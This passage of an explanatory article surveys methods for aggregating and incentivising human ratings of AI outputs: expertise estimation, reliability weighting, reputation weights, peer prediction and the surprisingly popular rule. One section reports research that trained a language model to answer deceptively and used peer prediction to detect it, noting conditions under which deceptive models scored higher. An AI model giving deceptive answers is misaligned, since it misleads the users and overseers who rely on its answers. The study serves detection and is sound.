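The team also simulated one rater who was right 90 percent of the time and two who were right 10 percent of the time. On four tests with three or more answer choices, REALM estimated the good rater's expertise at 0.84 to 0.98. Dawid–Skene did badly when all three raters labeled every question, because the two poor raters pulled its estimates toward the wrong consensus. On one test of science questions, a model trained on Dawid–Skene's labels was right 19 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for REALM. The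 language model may already contain information about the questions, which would give REALM a check on the raters that Dawid–Skene doesn't have.

On a test with only two choices, however, REALM estimated the good rater's expertise at just 0.28. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that the model's prediction and a random guess are hardest to tell apart when there are two choices. In addition, a simulated poor rater who is right 10 percent of the time on such a test is reliably wrong rather than guessing, and no value of β can represent that. REALM still ranked the raters correctly, and a mid-sized model reached 66 percent accuracy, close to the 68 percent it reached with correct labels. But developers should be wary of using these estimates to decide how far to trust each annotator, because a choice between two responses also has only two possible labels.

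### Weighting individual comparisons

Even good raters make mistakes, so another approach weights each comparison separately. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) applies this to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairwise choices without a separate reward model. Each comparison gets a weight from 0 to 1, where 1 means the label is trustworthy, 0.5 means it carries no information, and 0 means the opposite choice is correct. With one weight per rater instead of one per comparison, the same formula gives Crowd-BT.

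The method first trains the model normally. It then lowers the weight of any comparison whose label strongly conflicts with the model's prediction, trains again with the new weights, and repeats. Comparisons whose labels match the prediction, or conflict with it only mildly, keep their full weight.

The team took about 20,000 comparisons, reversed up to 30 percent of the labels at random and trained a small language model. They measured how often an automatic judge preferred the model's answers to those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels. As the share of reversed labels rose from 10 to 30 percent, this win rate fell from 46 to 35 percent for ordinary DPO. It stayed at 53 to 55 percent for the weighted method, about the same as for the best earlier method.

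The results for individual labels were much weaker. The method flagged only about 30 percent of the reversed labels, and at least half of the labels it flagged were correct, so Luo and colleagues chose settings for the language model that reduce the weight of suspicious labels without reversing them. They also proved that there is a limit on what can be inferred from a single label. If the true scores of two responses differed by two points and reversed labels were as common as correct ones, a method given that difference would still misclassify 12 percent of the labels, because honest raters choose the lower-scoring response that often.

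Random reversals are also easier to correct than mistakes with a pattern. In separate simulations, the method cut the relative error in the estimated preferences from 0.63 to 0.38 when the reversals were random, but only from 0.67 to 0.53 when they were tied to an irrelevant feature of the responses.

A specialist may prefer a plain answer with the right dose to a fluent one with the wrong dose. If the model has learned from the other 135 raters to favor the fluent answer, its prediction will conflict with the specialist's label. The method may then reduce the weight of the one label that could have corrected the model.

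### Weighting annotators by consistency

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many recorded judgments aren't preferences, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

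One proposal is for developers to repeat some items, vary their wording and order, and then exclude or down-weight responses that change without a good reason. When 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were, 16.7 percent of the paired ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings averaging 13 points higher.

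These figures show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that consistent annotators are more accurate. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, which may explain part of the link between consistency and high harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting improves reward models. They also point out that these checks miss people who consistently misread the question, such as an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

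Consistency weights would leave Output C's score at 0.90. The 135 ordinary raters would approve of it every time they saw it, and the 15 specialists would reject it every time, so all 150 would pass the consistency check.

### Entrenched elites

Unequal weights raise the question of who decides whose opinion counts more. Goyal and colleagues answer that their method combines information and isn't a form of voting, and that weighting sources by demonstrated accuracy is routine when combining information. This is a good answer for a drug dose, but it doesn't apply to Output A, which involves no question of fact.

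Influential raters can also shape the consensus that then confirms their influence. Hostile raters defeated X's filter this way in the simulations described earlier, and weights estimated from agreement have the same weakness. Test items with known answers are a partial safeguard, because a group can't change those answers by voting together.

Small differences in weight also limit the power of any elite. In the Community Notes data, raters at the 99th percentile have only about three times the weight of those at the 1st. But the specialists, who are a tenth of the raters, would need more than 4.5 times the weight of other raters to move C out of first place, which would give them over a third of the influence. If a developer gives a small group enough weight to overrule a mistaken majority on facts, that group becomes an elite unless the extra weight applies only to those facts.

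### Reputations built up and then spent

An attacker can rate honestly until an account has a high weight and then use it on a few targets. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this risk and don't claim to have removed it. They base each rater's weight on that rater's whole history, so a few dishonest ratings hardly affect it. If someone has rated 500 notes exactly in line with the notes' scores and then reverses five ratings of similar notes, their weight falls by only about 2 percent, so they can repeat the attack many times.

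The attacker has to do a lot of useful work first, and gains little from it while weights stay close to 1. Ten accounts at the 99th percentile have the influence of 14 or 15 ordinary ones. The attacker would gain much more in a system that gave its best raters ten times the usual weight.

Goyal and colleagues suggest letting old ratings fade, so that a reputation reflects recent behavior and people who improve can recover. Fading would make abuse take more effort, but it would also shorten the record behind each weight, and short records were unreliable in their own data. They also mention starting everyone at zero and making them earn influence. This would hold back new attackers, but also honest newcomers, and notes would take longer to get a verdict.

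### Weights earned in one field and used in another

Someone who knows about drug doses has no special authority on tone. In the running example, giving specialists more weight doesn't change the scores of A and B, because the specialists' tastes match those of the other raters. But if all 15 specialists belonged to the large camp, a weight of 9 would raise Output A's score from 0.67 to 0.81, and the large camp's medical knowledge would give it extra influence over taste. Bridging would keep A at 0.50, since the small camp would still reject it.

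A more direct solution is to give each rater a separate weight for each field. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this with three simulated raters, each right 90 percent of the time on one set of questions and 10 percent on two others. Their method learned nine weights, one for each rater on each set. The largest model reached 61 percent accuracy with these weights, compared with 55 percent when it weighted all labels equally and 65 percent with correct labels.

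In that test, each question came labeled with the set it belonged to. Real prompts often mix subjects, and a rater may be reliable on some questions within a field but not on others. Ghiasvand and colleagues propose calculating expertise from the content of each prompt, but haven't tested the idea. Narrower fields also leave fewer ratings for estimating each weight. Output C's tone and dose are parts of the same answer, so a single approval doesn't show which of them the rater was judging.

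## Peer prediction: rewarding honest judgments when there is no answer key

Majority voting, bridging and reputation weighting all start from what raters report. But a rater paid a flat fee per judgment can save time by approving everything unread, and a rater who expects a reward for fitting in may report what others will probably say. If a question has no answer key, the developer can't catch either rater by checking their answers. Peer prediction uses other raters' reports in place of the key, with a payment formula meant to make careful, honest judgment the most profitable choice.

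Peer prediction scores the raters, so the developer still needs an aggregation rule to score the outputs. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) treats aggregation as a separate problem. Even if peer prediction works perfectly on Output C, the medical answer with the wrong dose, the developer gets 15 honest rejections and 135 approvals, and a plain average is still 0.90. If the specialists are tempted by the payments to approve it too, the average rises to 1.00 and no aggregation rule can recover what they knew.

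### Paying for agreement

The simplest method pays a rater for matching another rater chosen at random. Suppose a specialist thinks Output C should be rejected, but only 14 of the other 149 raters reject it and 135 approve it. At a dollar per match, the specialist would earn an average of 9 cents by honestly rejecting it and 91 cents by falsely approving it.

Paying raters for agreement also rewards laziness. Suppose honest raters approve 87.5 percent of answers. When one rater approves an answer, a second approves it 90 percent of the time, and when the first rejects it, the second still approves it 70 percent of the time. Two honest raters then agree on 82.5 percent of answers, but someone who approves everything without reading agrees with an honest rater on 87.5 percent.

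Honesty is the best strategy only if raters can always expect their own judgment to be the most common one among other raters. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) call this condition self-dominance in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* and consider it a strong assumption. It fails when an enthusiastic majority approves most answers, because even a rater who rejects an answer should expect the next rater to approve it.

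### Scoring the forecast behind a report

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed the method that gave peer prediction its name. It uses a proper scoring rule, which scores probability forecasts so that people expect to do best by stating what they believe. Raters report only their own judgment. The system converts it into a forecast of the next rater's judgment and scores that forecast.

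In the example above, "approve" implies a 90 percent chance that the next rater approves, and "reject" implies a 70 percent chance. One proper scoring rule is:

score = 1 − (outcome − forecast)²

The outcome is 1 if the next rater approves and 0 otherwise. The expected scores are:

| Rater's real judgment | Reports "approve" | Reports "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Rejects | 0.75 | 0.79 |

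Honest reports earn more in both rows. A rater who dislikes the answer still expects the next rater to approve it, but the 90 percent forecast that goes with "approve" would be too high, so "reject" earns more.

The method depends on a common prior, a shared view of how judgments arise. The developer has to know the 90 and 70 percent figures, and raters have to believe them. A specialist looking at Output C knows that these figures don't fit it, because 91 percent of the other raters will approve it. For this specialist, "approve" earns 0.91 and "reject" earns 0.87, so the method rewards the wrong report.

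The developer could add a third option, "hidden error", with a forecast of 91 percent. But that forecast is almost the same as the one for "approve", so a rater would earn less than a ten-thousandth of a point more by being honest. Such a method can reward a judgment only to the extent that the judgment changes what the rater should expect from other raters.

#### Equilibria without information

In an equilibrium, no rater can gain by changing strategy alone. If everyone approves every answer, each rater scores 0.99, and anyone who switches to "reject" gets 0.91. Approving everything is therefore an equilibrium. It takes no effort and scores higher than honest rating, which averages about 0.90. Researchers call this equilibrium uninformative because the reports don't depend on the answers.

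*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that this problem is unavoidable in the simplest case, where two raters judge one item, have two possible reports and don't state their expectations. Every method that makes honesty an equilibrium in that case also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays the raters more.

More raters or a modified method can change this. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) proves that, when there are two possible reports, a suitable scoring rule rewards honesty more than any other equilibrium in which reports carry information. A slight modification to the method also makes honesty more rewarding than the uninformative equilibria.

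### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh used the fact that each rater judges several items. Their method pays for agreement on a shared answer and subtracts the agreement that the two raters' general habits would produce anyway:

reward = agreement − [x × y + (1 − x) × (1 − y)]

Agreement is 1 if the two reports match and 0 if they don't. The shares x and y are how often each rater approves other answers, with no answer used for both shares.

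Shnayder and colleagues give a small example in which the first rater judges two answers and the second judges three:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | Reject | Approve | | |
| Second rater | | Approve | Reject | Approve |

The raters match on Answer 2, which earns each of them 1 point. On the other answers, the first rater approves nothing (x = 0) and the second approves half (y = 0.5), so the method subtracts 0.5 and each rater gets 0.5. If both had approved everything, each would have earned 1 − 1 = 0. A rater who tosses a coin also earns zero on average.

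For two honest raters who are each right with probability p, when a share g of the answers is good, the average reward is:

2 × (2p − 1)² × g × (1 − g)

Raters who are right 90 percent of the time earn 0.32 per answer if half of the answers are good, but only 0.01 if 99 percent are good. The developer can multiply all rewards by a constant to make careful reading worthwhile, but the constant has to be very large when a chatbot rarely makes mistakes.

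Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that full effort and honesty form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays any rater more. This equilibrium is essentially the only one if there is any chance that a trusted, honest rater is among those judging each answer, even if the developer doesn't know who that rater is.

#### Correlated agreement for ratings on a scale

This method can fail when there are more than two possible reports. Two people grading from one to five could both report "one" whenever they think an answer deserves a one or a two. They would match more often but give the developer less information.

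Correlated agreement, which Shnayder and colleagues designed, fixes this by widening the definition of a match. For each pair of reports i and j, it compares how often they occur together on the same item with how often they would do so by chance:

Δ(i, j) = P(i and j) − P(i) × P(j)

If the difference is positive, the two reports count as a match. A four and a five on the same essay would usually count as a match, so raters don't have to adjust their grades to agree. As before, the method subtracts matches between reports on unrelated items.

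The team examined 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave one another. The original method requires Δ to be negative for every pair of different grades, which was true for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. Under correlated agreement, no strategy scores higher than honesty, and ignoring the item scores zero.

Some dishonest strategies can still pay as well as honesty, because a rater can swap two reports that match the same set of other reports without changing the payment. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that the developer must also know whether each pair of reports is positively or negatively correlated. Shnayder and colleagues offer a version that estimates this from the reports, but it needs many items.

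#### A specialist who sees what others can't

Even after chance agreement is subtracted, specialists can score lower for being honest. In the earlier Dawid–Skene example, 10 of the 100 answers contain an error that only specialists notice. If the developer compares each specialist with a random other rater, an honest specialist scores 0.22 per answer. A specialist who knowingly approves the 10 faulty answers scores 0.27, the same as an ordinary rater. Using these scores as reputation weights would also give honest specialists less influence than everyone else.

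The proofs don't cover this case because a specialist knows more than "approve" or "reject" can express. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* that most guarantees of this kind can fail when raters observe more than they are asked to report.

Adding a "hidden error" option helps only a little, because it removes the penalty for honesty without rewarding it. When a specialist chooses it, nearly everyone else approves, so "hidden error" and "approve" occur together more often than chance would predict. Correlated agreement would therefore count them as a match, and the specialist would earn the same for choosing either. Ordinary raters could also choose "hidden error" instead of "approve" without earning less.

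Comparing specialists only with one another works better. An honest specialist would then earn 0.33 per answer and a conforming one 0.21. But the developer would have to know who the specialists are, and a developer who knew that could also give the specialists' judgments more weight.

### Collusion on something easier to see

Raters can also agree to judge a feature that takes no effort to check. Suppose half the answers are long, and all raters secretly agree to approve only the long ones. Their reports always match on a shared answer and would match half the time by chance, so each rater earns 0.50. Honest raters with 90 percent accuracy earned 0.32. The theorems on honesty don't rule this out, because they assume raters can base their reports only on their judgment of quality or on chance.

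Shnayder and colleagues cite work that raises this objection and proposes checking a random fraction of reports against the truth. Showing each rater the items in a different random order prevents simpler schemes, such as approving every second answer, but raters can still see how long each answer is.

The theory also assumes that raters care only about their payment, so it offers little protection against someone who wants a particular result, such as a company promoting its own model on a leaderboard, unless the payments are worth more to them than the result. Users who rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually aren't paid, though Shnayder and colleagues point out that points or status could replace payment.

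### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a method that gives high scores to answers that are more common than people predicted. Each rater gives a judgment and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The score for the judgment is:

information score = ln(actual share giving that answer / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of all the predictions. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

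Suppose ordinary raters predict that 2 percent will reject Output C, while specialists correctly predict 10 percent. The geometric mean of all raters' predictions is about 2.3 percent, and 10 percent actually reject it. "Reject" scores ln(0.10 / 0.023), about 1.45, and "approve" scores −0.08. The specialists score higher by answering honestly, and the developer doesn't need to know who they are. The surprisingly popular rule uses a similar comparison to choose the answer itself.

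According to Prelec, honest answers maximize the expected score even for people who believe they are in the minority. The argument assumes that people share a common prior and treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who holds a view therefore usually expects it to be more common than others predict.

But the advantage depends on what the ordinary raters expect. If they predict that 20 percent will reject any medical answer, perhaps because some people always complain, "reject" scores −0.62 and "approve" scores 0.11. A shared misconception could also earn the same 1.45 as knowledge if few people predicted it.

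Prelec's method also faces practical obstacles. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that its guarantee requires the number of raters per item to grow without limit, which would cost too much for most labeling work. A later version works with small groups, but raters can earn the maximum reward by all giving the same answer. Shnayder and colleagues add that asking for predictions makes the task cumbersome and that people are notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities.

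### Experiments with people

Two experiments from 2014 reached different conclusions about whether people fall into uninformative equilibria. In one, by Gao and colleagues, people playing a repeated online game under a peer prediction method learned to coordinate on uninformative reports, but most reported honestly when their pay didn't depend on other players. Honesty took no extra effort in that setting, so the incentive could only do harm. Shnayder and colleagues consider this compelling evidence that uninformative equilibria are a real problem.

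Uninformative equilibria did not appear to be a problem in the other experiment, by Faltings and colleagues. Shnayder and colleagues suggest that the larger number of possible answers may have made it harder for participants to coordinate. People judging AI outputs usually choose between only two options, so the negative result may be more relevant.

Shnayder and colleagues also mention simulations in which artificial raters gradually adopt whichever strategies earn the highest rewards. Honesty was much more stable when it earned higher rewards than the alternatives. This result supports the later designs, but real annotators may not understand the formula well enough to learn from it.

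### Pairwise comparisons and rankings

The methods that subtract chance agreement assume that all tasks are alike, but comparisons between responses depend on one another. If most people prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they will probably also prefer X to Z. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this dependence to score raters who each judge a single pair.

Suppose a rater chooses X over Y. The developer scores that choice using a second rater, who compared Z with Y, and a third, who compared Z with X. If X is better than Y, Z is more likely to beat Y than to beat X. The first rater therefore gets 2 points if the second chose Z and loses 2 points if the third chose Z. A rater who chose Y over X gets the opposite score. Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that a rater can't expect to score higher by lying if the others are honest. Uninformed guessing averages zero points if the other raters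 guess too.

The team tested the formula on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. More than 75 percent would have received a positive payment for their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. A second dataset records whether users of a music site listen to Lady Gaga. There, a related formula that compares friends with non-friends gave an average payment of 0.37 for real answers and almost zero for random ones. Because both datasets already existed, the tests show that honest answers would have earned more than random ones, but they don't show that people would change their behavior for the money.

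The sushi test used a fairly uniform group of women aged 30 to 49, mostly from the same part of Japan, though the results were similar when the team relaxed these criteria. The method assumes that raters are similar before they see the items, and Chen, Feng and Yu warn that polarized preferences can violate this assumption.

For example, suppose a rater in the small camp prefers Output B to Output A. The developer scores this rater against two people in the large camp, who always prefer A to a third output, D, but are evenly split between D and B. The rater then loses 1 point on average by answering honestly and gains 1 point by pretending to prefer A. The formula penalizes the rater for a minority taste, even though the rater has made no mistake.

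#### Full rankings

In the 2026 work on ordinal agreement, raters are paid for ranking several responses in a similar order to their peers. Two raters each gain a point for every pair of responses they put in the same order and lose a point for every pair they put in opposite orders. If one rater reports X, Y, Z and another reports Y, X, Z, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each scores 1.

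This method pays raters simply for agreeing, which failed for approvals. It works better for comparisons because neither response is a safer guess when raters have no prior reason to favor one, whereas "approve" is nearly always the safer guess. If all raters see the same underlying order with some noise, each honest comparison is more likely to match a peer's than to contradict it. Raters can still agree to copy a fixed order, such as the order in which the responses appear. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* proposes shuffling and rephrasing the responses separately for each annotator to prevent this.

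In tests on simulated rankings and the same sushi data, the payments tracked the quality of a rater's report better than payments from the other methods did. But if all 135 ordinary raters prefer a fluent answer with the wrong dose to a plain correct one, a specialist still loses 0.81 points on average by ranking the correct answer higher and gains 0.81 by ranking it lower.

### When pay depends on a cutoff

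Most peer prediction methods guarantee that honesty gives the highest average score. But companies often pay a bonus only above a certain score, and a strategy with a lower average can have a better chance of reaching it.

Zhang and colleagues show this for the Peer Truth Serum, a method that gives raters a higher score for matching on a rare report. Suppose 10 percent of reports are rejections. A match on "reject" then scores 1 / 0.10 = 10, and a match on "approve" scores 1 / 0.90 = 1.11. If both raters reject 5 percent of answers and both approve 85 percent, an honest rater averages 1.44 per answer. Someone who rejects everything averages only 1.00 but doubles the chance of scoring 10, from 5 to 10 percent. A worker who needs a high score for a bonus may therefore prefer to reject everything.

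Zhang and colleagues therefore look for methods with stochastic dominance, meaning that for every possible cutoff, honesty gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching it as any other strategy does. One solution turns the score into the probability of winning a fixed prize. This works with any method whose scores are bounded, but it adds so much luck that the payment reflects a rater's effort much less closely. Dividing the questions into groups and holding a lottery for each group reduces this noise.

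Their own method, enforced agreement, is for questions with two possible answers. It fixes how many times each rater's reports may count as "approve". If the limit is 50 and a rater approves 70 answers, the program changes 20 of those approvals at random to rejections before it calculates agreement, so approving everything no longer helps. In most of the team's two-answer tests, this method measured effort more precisely than the other methods with the same guarantee.

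A quota controls only how many answers a rater approves. A specialist could still earn more by approving Output C, which 91 percent of the others will approve, and rejecting a good answer that is less popular.

### Assessing and paying preference annotators

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, ask how a company can tell whether an annotator is working carefully. In their model, an annotator judges a share η of comparisons carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. An expert then labels some of the same comparisons, and the expected agreement is:

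agreement with the expert = (1 + c × η) / 2

The number c measures how clear the comparisons are and how closely the expert's preferences match the annotator's. If c is 0.2, an annotator who is always careful agrees with the expert 60 percent of the time, and one who is careful on only 80 percent of the items agrees 58 percent of the time. Detecting such a small difference takes many checks.

The team calculated how many checks would be needed on four public collections of preference data. In three, even an ideal inspector who knew how the whole population would answer would need 100 to 500 checks per annotator to keep errors reasonably low. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, that could be up to half of the work. The fourth had clearer preferences and needed far fewer checks.

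As an alternative, the company can repeat some pairs, as in the consistency checks described earlier. The expected agreement is then:

agreement with oneself = 1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

Here δ is small if careful people rarely change their minds. With δ at 0.1, an annotator who is always careful repeats 95 percent of their choices, and one who is careful 80 percent of the time repeats 86 percent. That difference is much easier to detect.

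This avoids the pressure to conform, though it isn't peer prediction, since nobody's pay depends on another rater. Like the earlier checks, it misses people who are careless in a consistent way, because the model assumes that careless people answer at random.

Liu and colleagues also compared two kinds of contract, one that pays a single bonus above a cutoff and one that raises pay steadily with measured consistency. Both leave the company worse off than if it could observe quality directly. Quadrupling the number of checked items cuts this loss to about a quarter under steadily rising pay, but only to about half under the cutoff. These contract results are mathematical predictions of how self-interested annotators would respond. The data on human preferences are relevant only to the number of checks.

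### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to answers written by language models. No human raters take part. Several participant models answer a question, and another model, the "expert", estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after reading another's:

score = ln P(target's answer, given source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

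The source earns a high score if its answer makes the target's answer easier to predict, even if the two answers disagree. In principle, a well-informed source can help predict a less informed target, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. A specialist who could write "the dose is wrong, but most readers will miss it" might therefore earn as much as someone who approves, provided the expert model understood the comment, which carries information that a single click doesn't.

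The team used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Asking a model to judge the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

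In separate tests, peer prediction became better at distinguishing honest from deceptive models as the participants grew larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times larger. A direct judge did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the source's answer because it can't solve the problem itself, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and earns a lower score.

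The method's reliability varied with the size of the expert model and the subject. With an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, the scores for individual answers had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness. With an expert of 7 billion, the correlation was −0.16, while a direct judge of that size reached 0.24. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

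The guarantee of honesty again assumes a common prior. Qiu and colleagues proved that a large, varied pool of participants and experts can approximately replace this assumption, as long as their beliefs don't differ too much. The proof covers a participant who deceives alone, and the method can sometimes reward deception when most participants are deceptive. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest models scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest models usually still scored higher, although the results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

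## When the minority should prevail: telling knowledge from taste

In a tally, the 50 raters who reject Output A out of taste look much like the 15 who reject Output C because its dose is wrong, but only the 15 should overrule everyone else. To tell the groups apart, a developer needs some sign that dissent is based on knowledge, preferably one that doesn't require knowing in advance who the specialists are.

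What raters expect of each other may help show whether a minority's disagreement reflects knowledge or taste. A specialist who notices a wrong dose also knows that most people will miss it, whereas someone who misses it has little reason to expect objections.

### The surprisingly popular rule

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) builds an aggregation rule on this difference. Each rater gives a judgment and predicts what share of the other raters will give each judgment. The rule averages the predictions and chooses the answer that gets a larger share than predicted. The Bayesian truth serum uses a similar comparison to score raters rather than to choose an answer.

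Suppose ordinary raters predict that 97 percent will approve of Output C, and specialists predict 90 percent. The average prediction is (135 × 97 + 15 × 90) / 150 = 96.3 percent. Only 90 percent actually approve, so rejection gets 10 percent of the votes, more than the predicted 3.7 percent. "Reject" therefore wins under the rule, even though most raters approved.

Prelec and colleagues explain why this should work with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Imagine that 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 percent would say yes if it were not. People know these two figures but aren't sure which situation they are in. Someone who thinks there is a probability p that Philadelphia is the capital will predict this share of yes votes:

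p × 90% + (1 − p) × 60%

Anyone who isn't certain predicts that between 60 and 90 percent of people will answer "yes." The actual share is 60 percent, because Philadelphia isn't the capital, so "yes" falls short of the average prediction and "no" wins. The predictions for Output C fit the same pattern. If raters expect 98 percent approval for a sound answer and 90 percent for one with a hidden error, an ordinary rater who thinks C is seven times as likely to be sound as to have a hidden error will predict 97 percent.

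Asking raters how confident they are can't replace asking for predictions. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two imaginary questions on which ideal raters cast the same votes with the same confidence, although the correct answers differ:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
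| Share of yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

A rule that uses only votes and confidence must give the same answer to both questions, so it will get one wrong. The predictions distinguish the questions because "yes" gets fewer votes than people predicted on the first and more on the second.

### The same rule on a matter of taste

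Output A has 67 percent approval. If the large camp predicts 80 percent approval and the small camp predicts 50, the average prediction is 70 percent, which is above the actual figure, so "reject" wins. If the large camp predicts 70 percent instead, the average falls to 63 percent, which is below the actual figure, so "approve" wins. The verdict changes because the large camp guessed the small camp's size more accurately, even though nobody's opinion of A changed.

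The argument for the rule assumes that people would vote differently if some fact were different. There is no such fact in A, so the comparison only measures how well the camps know each other. A large camp whose members rarely meet anyone from the small camp would probably overestimate its own support and lose.

Careful wording can help separate knowledge from taste. Prelec and colleagues suggest asking which answer is more likely given the current evidence. A developer could similarly ask raters whether an output contains a factual error and, separately, whether they like it. Honest members of the small camp would then report no error in A, and the disagreement would appear only in answers to the second question.

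### Tests with people

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items in seven studies. Participants answered questions about state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and laypeople judged whether artworks cost more than $30,000. The rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which people also gave their confidence, it made 35.8 percent fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2 percent fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

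The improvement was 48 percent for state capitals but only 14 percent for general knowledge. The general knowledge study was the only one whose participants came from Mechanical Turk, and the average prediction was between 40 and 60 percent on 81 percent of its questions, compared with 22 percent in the other studies. The rule rarely overturns a majority when people predict a nearly even split, so developers who hire annotators on similar platforms may see gains closer to 14 percent than to 48.

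Later studies asked people to predict future events. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared the rule with a majority vote in three preregistered studies:

| Events and participants | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
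| Same games, students with the best quiz scores | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US election races, all online workers | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Same races, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Same races, workers with the best quiz scores | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did best with people who had shown their knowledge on a quiz, but it never beat a majority vote by more than seven events, a lead that could easily be chance. With self-described experts, it did worse than a majority vote.

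Lee, Danileiko and Vi reported good results for the surprisingly popular rule on football predictions by self-described experts, but later found a coding error. *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* lowered the rule's total from 174 correct games out of 256 to 170, slightly worse than a majority vote of the same people. The rule can overturn a majority on a very small difference. In one game, participants expected 20 percent to pick the Cleveland Browns over the Pittsburgh Steelers, and 22 percent did, so the rule chose the Browns, but the Steelers won.

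These predictions are a harder test than Output C, because nobody knows the winner of a game in advance, while the specialists know the correct dose. The state capitals are a closer match, since some participants know the answer. None of these experiments used AI outputs.

The surprisingly popular rule may be less useful when language models do the rating. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) inferred each model's expectations from how often the models agree, instead of asking for predictions. They proved that, on average, a majority vote then favors the correct answer at least as strongly as the rule does. They suggest that capable models have weaker shared biases than human crowds, so the rule has less to correct. But the basic proof assumes that the models' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, and that the answer options are shuffled so that none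 is expected more than the others. A hidden error that fools most models in the same way would violate the independence assumption.

### What can mislead the rule

A minority can be larger than predicted and still be wrong. A commenter on Stuart_Armstrong's *Why is the surprisingly popular answer correct?* (2017) asks what would happen if people were polled on whether homeopathy cures cancer. Believers know they are outnumbered, while others may underestimate how many believers there are. If 10 percent say yes and the average prediction is 4 percent, "yes" wins for the same reason "reject" wins on Output C.

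In theory this shouldn't happen, because the proof assumes that people know how the votes would split in each case, including how common the false belief is, but real people often don't. Prelec acknowledged in Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that minorities can be badly wrong, but said that in many situations people with more knowledge know what others will think. The rule therefore works best when the more knowledgeable people can predict what others think, and less well when two groups hold rival beliefs and misjudge each other's size.

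Carelessness can also hide a knowledgeable minority. In the earlier Dawid–Skene example, every rater wrongly rejects 10 percent of the good answers, and only the specialists reject the answers with hidden errors. Both kinds of answer then get 90 percent approval. Raters who know this will predict 90 percent either way, so neither verdict is more popular than predicted. The rule works only if good answers get noticeably more approval than flawed ones.

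The result for Output C also depends on predictions that many raters may not make carefully. Prelec and colleagues expect that people who find the task too hard will predict an even split or guess at random, which would move the result toward the majority's view. If just 21 of the 135 ordinary raters predicted 50 percent, the average would fall below 90 percent and "approve" would win.

A coordinated group could do the same thing on purpose. Ten ordinary raters could get Output C approved by predicting that nobody would approve of it, without changing their votes. Prelec and colleagues propose discouraging this by paying raters according to the Bayesian truth serum, but payment won't deter someone who cares more about the result. A developer could also use the median prediction, which would stay at 97 percent with either group's predictions included. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes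 that the original rule assumes raters don't act strategically, and develops a mechanism for voters who have both information and preferences.

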